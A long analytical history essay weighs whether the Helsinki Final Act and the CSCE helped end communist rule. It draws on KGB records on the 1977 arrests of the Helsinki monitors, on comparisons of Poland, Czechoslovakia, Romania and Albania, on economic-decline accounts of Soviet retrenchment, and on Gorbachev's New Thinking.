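Even when repression has worse consequences for a government, it may decide to accept them and repress dissent at least as often as before. The KGB's papers from early 1977 show officials making that decision.

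In the first days of January the KGB searched the homes of Moscow and Ukrainian monitors. The historian Ernst Wawra, in the collection by Peter and Wentker, reports that the searchers tried to plant incriminating items such as foreign currency and pornography. On 5 January Andropov and Rudenko (1977) told the party leadership that they were preparing further measures to end the monitors' activities. (This was Roman Rudenko, the Soviet prosecutor general, not Mykola Rudenko, who led the Ukrainian Helsinki group.) Three days later a bomb in the Moscow metro killed at least seven people, and false reports linking dissidents to the attack reached the foreign press.

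The decisive memorandum followed on 20 January. Andropov and Rudenko (1977), in *On Measures for the Curtailment of the Criminal Activities*, proposed a separate course for each of four people, and the Central Committee's secretaries agreed:

- Alexander Ginzburg, a founder of the Moscow group: arrest, and trial under Article 70, on anti-Soviet agitation, in the Kaluga region.
- Mykola Rudenko: arrest, and trial under the equivalent Ukrainian article in Donetsk, far from Kiev.
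- Tomas Venclova, a Lithuanian poet: permission to leave for the United States.
- Yuri Orlov: a charge under the milder Article 190, if possible without arrest during the investigation.

Officials held trials in provincial courtrooms to keep Western reporters and other dissidents away, and their lenient plan for Orlov suggests that they thought arresting the group's best-known member would be politically damaging. They would probably not have taken these precautions if they had been indifferent to foreign opinion. To this extent, Thomas is right that repression risked political damage.

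Andropov and Rudenko, however, drew the opposite conclusion from it. In their view, the monitors persisted because they believed Western support made them invulnerable. The two men expected a bad reaction abroad but recommended the arrests anyway, partly to show Western governments that pressure over human rights achieved nothing, and partly to keep the allied communist governments from thinking that Moscow had given in. Western attention was therefore one reason for the arrests. The six-link chain leaves out that possibility and assumes that scrutiny gives a government a motive to hold back.

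The police arrested Orlov on 10 February 1977 and held him for fifteen months before his trial in May 1978. The judge heard none of the defence's proposed witnesses and did not let the defence quote the group's documents. Andropov told the Politburo that summer that the plan had been a three-year sentence, but that Orlov's behaviour had "forced" the court to impose seven years in a camp and five in exile. Mykola Rudenko had received the same sentence in 1977. Ginzburg got eight years and Shcharansky thirteen. In 1981 a court sentenced Anatoly Marchenko, another founder of the group, to ten years and five of exile. The KGB's report for 1977 counted 28 active members of the human-rights movement who had been prosecuted. The authorities were harshest in Ukraine, where they quickly imprisoned seven monitors.

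The group worked fairly freely for nine months, which Thomas's supporters can read as restraint. Wawra thinks the main reason was that the KGB underestimated the group, because it had silenced earlier ones with warnings and expected to do so again. He allows, though, that officials at first feared the Western response more than they feared a few typescripts. From outside, a delay caused by overconfidence looks the same as one caused by embarrassment, and the records he cites don't settle how much each mattered.

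Other governments in the Soviet bloc also imprisoned dissidents. In October 1979 a Prague court sentenced Havel to four and a half years in prison, and it also sentenced several other members of a committee that defended political prisoners. The Polish government interned about 10,000 people after it imposed martial law in December 1981. Brier writes that every leading human-rights activist in the Soviet bloc was in prison or in exile when the Madrid meeting closed in 1983. That same year, Solidarity's Brussels office observed that neither the Final Act nor any other international agreement had restrained the Polish leadership since martial law began.

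### Selvage and "transformation by linkage"

The Helsinki effect would have few defenders if nothing had changed after 1983. *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025) summarises the findings of the historian Douglas Selvage, who has worked through the files of the Warsaw Pact's security services. Selvage agrees that the KGB and its East German counterpart, the Stasi, had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82. But they could not stop Western activists and legislators from lobbying, and their own governments still wanted Western economic help and arms-control agreements. So the people who could grant or refuse those requests kept hearing about the prisoners. Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage".

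This account differs from Thomas's in emphasis. A dissident movement has to survive only long enough to supply names and evidence, and people in Washington or Brussels can then carry on the campaign. Success depends on what the government under pressure needs at the time, as in Risse and Sikkink's model, so a campaign can fail in 1977 and succeed in 1986 even if no one's values have changed.

Poland's record fits the Helsinki effect well. Gunter Dehnert, in the same German collection as Wawra, describes how Milewski's office lobbied delegations in Madrid. The 1983 concluding document included a passage on the right to form trade unions, based on a Danish proposal. The office considered this a stronger basis for independent organisations than the Final Act alone. The Polish authorities, who wanted to regain their international standing, partly for economic reasons, took the lobbying seriously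 enough that in December 1984 a military prosecutor asked whether the office had tried to make the Polish delegation's work harder. In September 1986 Warsaw released its remaining political prisoners, and five months later Washington lifted the last of the sanctions it had imposed over martial law.

Romania, where Western economic leverage weakened, also supports the argument. Nicolae Ceaușescu spent the 1980s paying off his country's foreign debts, and in 1988 he gave up the US trade privileges that Congress had made conditional on emigration. He then had less to lose by repressing dissent, and his government remained among the most repressive in the bloc.

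It is hard to tell how much of this to credit to the CSCE. A government that needs loans is vulnerable to almost any demand its lenders make, and the United States could have imposed sanctions on Poland without the Final Act. The Helsinki process influenced what the lenders demanded. It kept human rights on the agenda of East-West meetings and gave Western governments an agreed text to cite, so a Polish official could not easily dismiss the subject as an American whim. I think the text made it easier to press Poland on human rights, but most of the pressure came from Poland's economic dependence.

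The KGB also seems to have changed its view of the main threat in these years. *Defining the Ideological 'Enemy'*, a study of KGB reports on hostile ideology, treats détente and the CSCE as the main perceived threat only for 1975–80. For 1981–85, it names Reagan's campaign against communism and the American arms build-up instead. We would expect this shift if the KGB believed it had dealt with the monitors.

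### Did the more exposed countries change sooner?

All the Warsaw Pact states signed the Final Act on the same day, so signing it cannot explain why some changed before others. Any measure of exposure to the Helsinki process must vary between states, such as how many people invoked the Act and how many contacts they had abroad.

| Country | Independent groups before 1988 | How communist rule gave way |
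|---|---|---|
| Poland | KOR from 1976; Solidarity, ten million members in 1980–81, then underground | Negotiations from February 1989, partly free election in June |
| Hungary | Small circles of intellectuals | Party reformers negotiated free elections during 1989 |
| Bulgaria | Almost none | Party colleagues removed Todor Zhivkov on 10 November 1989 |
| Czechoslovakia | Charter 77, under 2,000 signatories | Mass demonstrations from 17 November 1989 |
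| Romania | Isolated protests | Violent uprising, December 1989 |
| Albania (outside the CSCE until 1991) | No organised opposition | Student protests, December 1990; election defeat, March 1992 |

Poland and Romania, at the two ends of the Warsaw Pact countries, fit Thomas's argument, but the countries in between do not. Czechoslovakia had the group most closely tied to Helsinki, yet its leaders stayed in power until after Zhivkov had fallen in Bulgaria. *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, by Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, dates Bulgaria's first human-rights dissidents to the 1980s. Hungary moved almost as early as Poland, though its opposition could muster only about 250 signatures in 1979 to protest against the Prague trial. The Soviet Union, where Helsinki monitoring began, was the last Warsaw Pact state in which the Communist Party lost power.

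The ruling party's attitude predicts the order better. Hungary's leaders were prepared to negotiate, while Czechoslovakia's had come to office after 1968 with the Soviet army's help and could not condemn the invasion without discrediting themselves. Helsinki might have encouraged the Hungarian reformers, but showing this would require evidence about the reformers rather than about dissidents.

Bulgaria does offer one striking piece of evidence for the CSCE's influence. In October 1989 the participating states held a meeting on the environment in Sofia. A new group called Ecoglasnost collected signatures in a city-centre park during the meeting, and police beat its members while the foreign delegates were in town. The government then backed down and let the group march to parliament with its petition. Zhivkov lost office a week after the meeting closed. The meeting had given a tiny movement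 room to act, as Thomas's theory predicts. But Zhivkov was removed by his own colleagues, who had been planning it and had made sure that Moscow did not object.

The Helsinki Final Act could do little where the police were thorough and the opposition had no protection, as in Romania. In 1977 the novelist Paul Goma wrote in support of Charter 77 and gathered about 200 signatures for an appeal on human rights. The authorities arrested him within weeks, and by the end of the year he was in France. Ceaușescu also used the language of human rights, declaring in 1978 that nobody could speak of such rights in a society that denied millions the chance to earn a living.

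### Albania, which stayed out until 1991

Albania seems to be the only available comparison, because it was the only Eastern European country whose communist leaders kept it out of the CSCE until 1991. They lost power anyway. If the Final Act had been necessary for a communist government to fall, Albania's should have survived.

Using newly opened Albanian archives, Mëhill Kaba finds that Albania's absence was not mainly due to pressure from China, its patron in the early 1970s, as had usually been assumed. Pap reports that the leadership objected on ideological grounds and also recognised that stability at home depended on isolation. That they stayed out partly for fear of outside contact is modest evidence for Thomas, since they had every incentive to judge the risk correctly. It also makes Albania a poor comparison case, because a government that avoids conferences for this reason will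 also shut out tourists, newspapers and foreign broadcasts, and we can't tell which of these exclusions mattered.

Diffusion from other countries is a worse problem. The comparison works only if events in the countries that signed did not affect the one that stayed out. Albanians could pick up Italian and Yugoslav television, and by the time students demonstrated in Tirana in December 1990, they and their rulers knew that Ceaușescu had been overthrown and executed a year earlier. If the Final Act contributed to the changes in Poland or Czechoslovakia, and those changes contributed to the Albanian one, then Helsinki affected Albania before it signed, and the comparison would understate that effect. The Albanian government had also begun to end its isolation before the demonstrations, becoming an observer at the CSCE in June 1990. It joined in June 1991 and signed the Final Act that September,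 six months before the election that removed the communists.

The Albanian case shows only that a communist government could fall in 1990–92 without fifteen years of Helsinki commitments, once the governments of neighbouring communist states had fallen. It does not show whether the first of those governments could have fallen without such commitments.

### Roots older than Helsinki

Brier's main complaint is that the literature credits the CSCE with creating movements that already existed. He traces Soviet rights activism to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician Aleksandr Volpin proposed that citizens should demand that the authorities obey the Soviet constitution. By 1968 the movement had a regular underground bulletin, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, and in 1969 it formed its first organised group, which petitioned the UN. Richardson-Little and colleagues describe how Catholics and disillusioned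 Marxists in Poland found common ground in ideas of human dignity after the student protests of 1968, and trace the ethos of KOR to their conversations.

They add that the idea of human rights was not a Western import either. By the 1960s, East European legal theorists had developed an official doctrine that socialism delivered a superior form of human rights, with economic and social rights alongside political ones. The Soviet bloc also accepted the UN covenants sooner than most Western countries; the United States did not ratify the covenant on civil and political rights until 1992. Citizens took some of these promises literally. Bulgarian workers had been told since the 1960s that higher output would bring them more social rights, and when it didn't, they began to frame their complaints in terms of rights.

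These findings weaken any version of the Helsinki effect in which Western norms introduced human rights to countries where the idea was absent. They do less to weaken the claim that the Final Act made existing dissent more effective, which Brier accepts for the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. The petitioners of 1969 wrote to the UN and got no answer, whereas Orlov had a review meeting to write for. And if communist rulers had already been promising human rights for years, it is easier to see why they found it so awkward to be held to the Final Act.

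In *The Last Utopia* (2010), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, in many places at once, as people lost faith in socialism and other grand political projects. On this view, the Final Act benefited from a change in Western opinion that was already under way. In the same decade, exiles, church groups and sympathetic members of Congress campaigned vigorously against the military governments of Chile and Argentina. They played much the same roles as the Helsinki network, although they could not cite the Final Act.

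Latin America does suggest that a human rights network can manage without the Helsinki Final Act. But it still needs a forum, and campaigners there used the UN and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which inspected Argentina in 1979. The Soviet bloc had no such regional body. Moyn's argument explains why Western audiences were willing to listen to Orlov, but it was the CSCE that gave him a regular hearing among governments. The CSCE was the smaller factor, but I don't think the willingness of Western audiences makes it redundant.

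### Were there enough dissidents to matter?

Garton Ash's "Helsinki myth" is a judgement on Western policy, to which he gives much less credit than to the opposition's courage. But the two were connected, because activists in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw asked for Western attention and planned around the review meetings. If we credit their courage with part of the outcome, some credit must also go to the Western attention and the meetings they chose to use. His argument is stronger for Solidarity, which owed its size to Polish wages, Catholicism and the failures of the Polish Communist Party, and would have been formidable without the Final Act.

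Stephen Kotkin goes further in *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution from Jan Gross. He argues that outside Poland there was hardly any organised opposition to bring a government down. The groups that historians call "civil society" amounted to a few hundred people in most countries. The real society, with organisation, money and communications, was the ruling establishment of party officials, police and managers, and it collapsed from within, as a bank fails when its depositors lose confidence in it. The membership figures support his argument, as does the sequence of events in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where enormous crowds appeared within weeks even though there had been very few known dissidents.

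The best reply is that dissidents mattered once the crowds had come out. On 19 November 1989, two days after the Prague police had beaten student marchers, Havel and other veterans of Charter 77 helped to found Civic Forum, which spoke for the demonstrators and negotiated the government's surrender within three weeks. Twelve years of harassment had given them reputations and a habit of working together across political lines, and publicity abroad had helped keep some of them from being forgotten. In Romania, where the police had prevented any similar group from forming, former Communist officials took over instead. A small opposition can therefore influence who takes power, and perhaps how peacefully, even when it is too weak to explain why the old government fell. Kotkin's explanation for the fall begins with failing economies and foreign debt.

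## Can Soviet economic decline explain the outcome without the CSCE?

Failing economies might explain both Soviet restraint and the collapse of Moscow's allies. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make the fullest economic case, which doesn't depend on the CSCE. They try to explain "retrenchment", the Soviet decision in the later 1980s to cut military spending and foreign commitments while opening the country to Western business. They argue that the old foreign policy cost more every year while the Soviet Union could afford less, until even officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas could not say how to keep paying for it. They don't claim to explain the mass protests in Prague or the break-up of the Soviet state.

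### How far the economy had declined

Economists agree that Soviet growth slowed after the 1950s but disagree about how far it fell. In 1993 the economic historian Mark Harrison compared three series for the average annual growth of national income, in per cent:

| Period | Soviet official figures | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
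| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The official statisticians left out most services and counted many disguised price rises as real growth. The CIA reworked their data to measure total output, including services. Grigory Khanin, a Soviet economist, tried to remove the hidden inflation and found that growth had almost stopped by the early 1980s. Soviet leaders seem to have believed something close to his estimate. Vadim Medvedev, a member of Gorbachev's Politburo, recalled that they assumed industrial growth had ended by then and that real incomes had fallen.

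Even these figures may overstate the Soviet economy's performance. Its goods were so poor and so badly maintained that factories had to keep replacing them, and some of the output counted in the statistics was useless. Most economists therefore doubt that 3 per cent growth in the Soviet Union was worth as much as 3 per cent in the United States.

In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Brooks and Wohlforth compare this with Britain, which lagged Germany by 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913 and changed its foreign policy as a result. Britain had several rivals and could hope they would weaken one another, whereas the Soviet Union had only one and had never come close to matching its output. By a CIA estimate that many economists consider generous, Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of the American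 level in 1970.

Defence took roughly 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s. The lower figure is the CIA's, and the higher is from the economist Clifford Gaddy, who based it on the defence sector's share of the workforce. Both had to estimate the total because the published budget hid most military spending and the state set weapons prices. The CIA counted the forces and estimated their cost in roubles. In 1976 it raised its estimate of the burden from 6–8 per cent of output to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had found that Soviet weapons were more expensive than it had thought. Among Soviet officials, Gorbachev spoke of 20 per cent, while Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, argued for less than 12 and later conceded that it might have been 15. Brooks and Wohlforth say that the burden was at least four times the American one, but the United States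 spent around 5 per cent of its output on defence in 1980, so three to four times is a safer estimate.

The allies were also expensive. They paid for Soviet oil and raw materials with goods that would hardly have sold on the world market, while the easily reached Soviet deposits ran out and extraction costs rose. After martial law, Moscow also subsidised large loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. The Central Committee put foreign aid alone at 2 per cent of output at the beginning of the 1980s. In 1984 Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, openly told the allies to start meeting their economic responsibilities.

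Brooks and Wohlforth's most original argument is about technology. From the late 1970s, Western and Japanese companies increasingly shared the cost of research with foreign competitors and spread production across many countries. By one count, such agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from fewer than seven a year in 1970–75 to 271 a year in 1984–87. The Soviet Union was shut out of both, and buying or stealing finished machines was a poor substitute. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, compared with 8.7 million in the United States.

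That year the Soviet government legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s. But Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and Soviet officials understood that these restrictions would stay while Soviet foreign policy looked threatening. Economic need therefore gave Moscow a reason to care about what Western governments wanted, including fewer missiles and fewer political prisoners.

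### Oil, grain and foreign debt

Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's market reforms after the Soviet collapse, puts more weight on food. In *Collapse of an Empire* (2007), he argues that the Soviet system was inherently unstable and that only the timing and manner of its fall were uncertain. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New insights on the Soviet Union's collapse*, he traces the problem to grain production, which stagnated between 1966 and 1990 while 80 million people moved from farms to cities. Russia had been the largest grain exporter before the First World War and became the largest importer. It paid for the grain with hard currency (money such as dollars that foreign sellers would accept), much of it earned from oil.

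Gaidar, quoted in CBS News' *All About Oil*, dates the Soviet collapse from 13 September 1985, when the Saudi oil minister announced that his country would stop protecting the oil price. Oil fell from about $30 a barrel that autumn to about $10 the following summer. The Reform Club's *The Demise of the USSR* (2007), a blog post on a lecture by Gaidar, reports his estimate that the Soviet Union lost $20 billion. If he meant an annual loss, the figure looks too high, because Western estimates put total Soviet hard-currency earnings from oil at around $15 billion a year before the price fell.

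The payments data don't show an immediate crisis either. In Brooks and Wohlforth's table, the Soviet Union had a small hard-currency surplus in 1986, the year oil prices collapsed. It ran deficits of $2.3 billion in 1987, $3.7 billion in 1989, and $11.8 billion in the first half of 1990 alone. Moscow could cut imports and borrow for a few years. Cheap oil shortened the time Gorbachev had, but it did not determine what he did in 1987 or 1988. A City Journal review of Gaidar's book objects that he makes the economy the only cause and treats dissidents such as Sakharov as minor actors. The objection is fair, but it applies more to how the system fell than to why it was in trouble.

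The allied governments had a more urgent problem with foreign creditors. In *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022), the historian Fritz Bartel argues that after the 1973 oil shock, governments in both blocs could no longer pay for everything they had promised their citizens. Communist governments postponed the problem by borrowing from Western banks. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980 and new loans became scarce, governments everywhere had to break some promises. Margaret Thatcher could close coal mines, accept mass unemployment and still win elections. Communist parties justified their rule by providing full employment and cheap food, and they had no electoral mandate to fall back on when they took either away.

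Poland owed about $25 billion in hard currency in 1980 and about $40 billion in 1989. Hungary owed about $20 billion in 1989, the most per head in the Soviet bloc. At the end of October 1989, East Germany's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that the country owed the equivalent of 49 billion West German marks and would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent just to stop the debt from growing. The West German central bank later calculated a net debt of about 20 billion marks, partly because East Germany's secretive foreign-trade agency had held reserves that Schürer's figure left out. The leaders had only Schürer's higher figure when they made their decisions that autumn.

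Poland fits Bartel's argument best. In November 1987 the government held a referendum on economic reforms that included steep price rises, and too few voters approved. It raised prices anyway, and strikes followed in the spring and summer of 1988. The government then opened talks with Solidarity because it needed to share the blame for austerity with partners whom workers trusted. Debt explains much of why Polish leaders wanted to negotiate then, but not why there was a national opposition to negotiate with. A communist government also didn't need heavy debt to fall once its neighbours had fallen, since Czechoslovakia had borrowed little and Romania had finished paying off its debts by the spring of 1989.

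### Poland in December 1981

If rising costs explain Soviet retrenchment, they should have had some influence before 1985, and Brooks and Wohlforth find that they did. Brezhnev and his two successors limited the growth of military spending, and in 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders about keeping it under control. A KGB veteran recalled Andropov saying in 1980 that the Soviet Union had used up its quota of foreign interventions.

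The Politburo's discussion of Poland on 10 December 1981 is stronger evidence, because keeping Poland communist was about as important to Moscow as any foreign aim it had. The Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, had not yet decided whether to impose martial law. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg, 2014) quotes the record of the meeting, in which Andropov said that Soviet troops would not go in "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". Gromyko and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, also ruled out an invasion, and nobody proposed invading if the Polish communists lost control. Andropov opposed an invasion because he expected the West to respond with "very burdensome" economic and political sanctions, and he thought the leadership had to put the Soviet Union's own needs first.

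Mark Kramer, who brought many of these documents to English-speaking readers, regards Andropov's remark about Solidarity as an anomaly. He points out that Soviet leaders already worried about relative decline in 1980, yet none would have considered the liberalising steps that Gorbachev later took. He thinks ideology must explain much of the difference. Wohlforth, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, objects that framing the question as ideology against power is too crude. Trachtenberg goes further, suggesting that Moscow had made the essential decision about Eastern Europe years before Gorbachev. He notes that the Politburo kept to its position even when it seemed that Jaruzelski might refuse to act without a promise of Soviet help.

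Jaruzelski imposed martial law three days later, so the Politburo never faced a Poland run by Solidarity. We can't know whether Andropov's resolve would have lasted. The record shows that men with no sympathy for New Thinking gave heavy weight to the likely consequences of an invasion. It offers little evidence that the CSCE influenced them, because the passages Trachtenberg quotes mention sanctions but not the Final Act.

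Trachtenberg also questions when the decline began. Brooks and Wohlforth place the sharp turn in the mid-1970s and expect leaders to have recognised it a few years later. This timing suits their argument because it puts the pressure for change close to Gorbachev's rise to power. Trachtenberg thinks that both the Soviet leadership and American specialists had seen the problem by the late 1960s. The CIA column in the table above supports him, since its largest drop comes after 1970. If he is right, the economic explanation has to account for a decade in which Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind and still sent troops into Afghanistan. He responds by suggesting that Soviet policy under Brezhnev was more moderate than Western observers believed.

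### Could Moscow have responded differently?

In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), the political scientist Robert English accepts that economic decline was necessary for the Soviet reforms but denies that it was sufficient. He argues that many of the intellectuals around Gorbachev acted from ideals they had held for years, and that conservatives obstructed arms control and gave way only because Gorbachev was a skilful politician. On this view, a different leader could have responded to the same decline with a different policy.

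Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, reply that they consider retrenchment the most likely response and never called it inevitable. If other policies had been equally attractive, they would expect the hard-liners to have had a worked-out alternative, and they have not found one. English's best candidate comes from General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, who recalled wanting to drop Third World clients, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching every American weapon. In the same interview, however, Gareev said he had also favoured smaller armed forces and fewer troops in Eastern Europe, which are themselves forms of retrenchment. He also wanted a crash programme in military electronics, when defence already took about 80 per cent of Soviet spending on science.

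English suspects the hard-liners have hidden their alternatives. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that by the late 1990s, with nostalgia for the Soviet Union growing, a retired general had every reason to boast that he had offered a better plan. They also quote men with no reason to protect Gorbachev, including Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who joined the 1991 coup against him. Yazov said the country had lacked the strength to keep opposing NATO and had to find a way out of the arms race.

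This argument is persuasive about new strategies but less so about continuing existing policy, which a leader can do without anyone defending it in a memorandum. Gorbachev himself did so at first, planning higher military spending for 1986–90, escalating the war in Afghanistan and agreeing to send more arms to Soviet clients. Brooks and Wohlforth say that he turned to deeper cuts only after his attempt to speed up the economy had failed. The budget deficit supports their dating, since it rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. But part of that deficit came from his own programme. By the CIA's figures, the economy was still growing by about 2 per cent in 1988, and output collapsed only in 1990. An essay from the Hoover Institution dates the end of central planning to reforms between 1986 and 1988 that took economic powers away from the industrial ministries and then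 from the party. Some of the pressure behind the later concessions therefore came from choices that another leader might not have made.

Nuclear weapons made the Soviet retreat less dangerous. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that neither the realist nor the liberal account works unless nuclear weapons are central to it. A state that can destroy any invader has less need for buffer territory, which helps explain how a declining power could give up Eastern Europe without fearing for its survival. Brooks and Wohlforth treat this as a margin of safety that made retrenchment easier to accept. But the Soviet Union had had its arsenal for decades, so the weapons can't explain the timing of the retreat.

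China reformed a failing economy while its ruling party kept its monopoly of power. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping's government let peasant households farm for profit and opened coastal zones to foreign investors, and in 1985 it announced that it would cut a million soldiers. These changes resemble the retrenchment and opening that Brooks and Wohlforth describe. Yet in June 1989 the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, to clear protesters from central Beijing. Gaidar's comparisons suggest that Moscow could not simply have copied the economic reforms, because China in 1980 was about as poor and as rural as the Soviet Union had been in 1930. That is a good reason to doubt that farm reform would have rescued the Soviet economy, but it has no bearing on whether a government will shoot demonstrators. China therefore counts heavily against any claim that economic weakness obliges a ruling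 party to tolerate opposition.

The early 1980s in the Soviet Union support the same conclusion. The years with the lowest growth in the table were also the years in which the KGB finished breaking up the Helsinki groups. Holding a few hundred dissidents in labour camps costs far less than keeping an army in Eastern Europe, so a government that only wants to save money has little reason to release them. Economic decline can explain why Moscow wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but to explain why it released political prisoners, we need either a leader who wanted to free them or a foreign government that asked for their release and had something to offer in return.

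### Did trade and credit make human-rights demands effective?

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument allows the CSCE a role that they don't explore. In their reply to English, they write that Gorbachev would have been "quite happy to hold on" to Eastern Europe had its citizens not organised against their governments. Economic pressure made Moscow less willing to keep those governments in power, but it had to decide whether to do so only because people in Poland and elsewhere opposed them. Any help the Final Act gave opposition movements, which was greater in Prague than in Warsaw, therefore adds to the economic explanation without competing with it.

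The Helsinki process also influenced what Western governments asked of Poland in return for economic relief. Commercial banks wanted repayment and seldom cared about political prisoners, so human rights demands had to come from governments, and the United States was making them before Helsinki. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow rejected the condition in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It reached 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders hoped for an arms treaty and better trade, and was below 1,000 by 1986. Emigration rose and fell with Moscow's hopes of a bargain, much as Risse and Sikkink's argument about vulnerability predicts. It did not follow the Final Act, which was in force during both the rise and the later fall.

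Economic need also gives little leverage when the buyer has another supplier. President Carter stopped most American grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 to punish it for invading Afghanistan. The Soviet Union needed foreign grain as badly as Gaidar says, but it bought from Argentina and other exporters, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan.

West Germany had more success with East Germany, which had no other lender once the banks became nervous. In 1983 and 1984 Bonn guaranteed nearly two billion marks in bank loans, and East Germany dismantled the automatic guns on its border fences and eased some family travel. Freer travel and family contact were Basket III subjects, so the deal did put part of the Final Act into practice, but Bonn had been seeking the same things in its own talks with East Berlin before 1975. In early November 1989, after Schürer had presented his figures,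 East German officials asked for much larger credits. On 8 November Chancellor Helmut Kohl said publicly that the ruling party must give up its monopoly of power, allow independent parties and promise free elections. None of these creditor's demands appeared in the Final Act.

Gaidar makes a similar claim about the use of force inside the Soviet Union. Latvian Abroad's *Oil and collapse of Soviet empire* (2007) reports his account that Western governments told Moscow it would not get a $100 billion credit if it crushed the Baltic independence movements. Soviet troops still killed fourteen people in Vilnius in January 1991, so the blog is wrong to conclude that the message settled the matter and nothing happened. The hope of Western money may be one reason the troops did not go on to remove the Lithuanian government, but it did not prevent the first attack.

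## How much depended on Gorbachev, and did the CSCE influence him?

Soviet leaders had worried about the economy for years before Mikhail Gorbachev responded by freeing political prisoners and letting Eastern Europe go its own way. The political scientist Archie Brown (2010) argues in *Gorbachev and Perestroika* that this change depended on Gorbachev himself. In Brown's judgement, Gorbachev was the only reformer by disposition among the Politburo's voting members in March 1985, and the state of the country did not force him to take the course he did. If Brown is right, anything that influenced Gorbachev could have had very large effects, and the CSCE may have been one of those influences.

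### The choice of March 1985

Konstantin Chernenko died on the evening of 10 March 1985. Gorbachev, the party's second secretary, called a Politburo meeting that night and chaired it. His colleagues put him in charge of the funeral commission, a job that had gone to the next leader the previous two times. The following afternoon the Politburo nominated him and the Central Committee elected him, both unanimously. He was 54, and he owed his position largely to Andropov, who had greatly widened his responsibilities.

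Gorbachev's colleagues did not choose him to reform the system. Heydar Aliyev, one of the ten voting members of the Politburo, said in 1990 that none of them had known Gorbachev would be a reformer. They could see that he was capable and energetic and already ran much of the party's business, at a time when three leaders had died in 28 months. Foreign observers usually named two rivals: Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow party organisation, and Grigory Romanov, who supervised the arms industry. Neither had shown any interest in political reform, and Gorbachev removed both from the Politburo within a year.

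Brown (2021), in *Mikhail Gorbachev*, concludes that none of Gorbachev's colleagues would have opted for democratisation or told other nations that they could choose their own political system. He bases this on Politburo transcripts, later interviews and memoirs. A man's cautious record before 1985 is weak evidence of how he would have used power, because Gorbachev's colleagues had worked beside him for years without guessing what he would do, and he didn't yet know himself how far he would go. The memoirs and late interviews are better evidence, because by then nobody needed to hide liberal opinions and several of these men were still defending the old order.

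In *Human Choices that Ended the Cold War*, Blanton suggests a different comparison, in which Andropov lives through the 1980s. Andropov was the Soviet ambassador in Budapest when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and Blanton thinks the memory of that year would have deterred protesters. But Andropov also ruled out sending troops to Poland in December 1981, so a different leader might have been as reluctant as Gorbachev to invade an ally. Unlike Gorbachev, though, that leader would probably have kept pressing allied governments to arrest their opponents, as Moscow had pressed Jaruzelski.

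Gorbachev's office also gave his opinions unusual weight in foreign affairs. Brown reckons that changing about five people could transform Soviet foreign policy: the general secretary, his chief foreign-policy adviser, the foreign minister and two department heads in the Central Committee. Gorbachev had replaced the other four within a year. Economic policy, by contrast, depended on scores of ministries and on factory managers and regional party secretaries across the country, many of whom stood to lose from reform.

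### New Thinking and the speech of December 1988

Gorbachev set out the main ideas of New Thinking at a party congress in February 1986. He argued that nobody could win a nuclear war and that no country could make itself safe by making its adversary less safe, so security had to rest more on political agreement than on weapons. The historian Yuliya von Saal, in Peter and Wentker's collection, points out that Andrei Sakharov had illegally circulated much the same ideas in the 1960s.

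In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many Western governments at first took this for propaganda, but Anatoly Chernyaev, who would soon become Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race because he reasoned that "nobody would attack us if we disarmed completely". Blanton regards this change in thinking as decisive. A leader who didn't expect an invasion had much less use for Eastern Europe as a barrier.

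Gorbachev took almost three more years to apply the idea to Soviet troops in Europe. At the United Nations in December 1988, he announced the cut of half a million men and said that Soviet forces in the European part of the country and on allied territory would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings. An army needs such units to attack, so withdrawing them reassured Western planners more than removing the same number of infantry would have.

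In the same speech he promised freedom of choice, which publicly contradicted the Brezhnev Doctrine. His interpreter that day, Pavel Palazhchenko, later wrote that it was hard to find even traces of Marxism-Leninism in the text. Gorbachev repeated the principle to a group of Western and Japanese statesmen in January 1989, and his Politburo ally Vadim Medvedev warned him of a coming crisis in Eastern Europe. According to Brown, Gorbachev answered that whatever happened, the East Europeans would have to decide for themselves how to live.

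That exchange is good evidence that he understood the risk, but it doesn't show that he expected the communist parties to lose power. He seems to have hoped that leaders like himself would replace the old guard and win their citizens' support for a reformed socialism.

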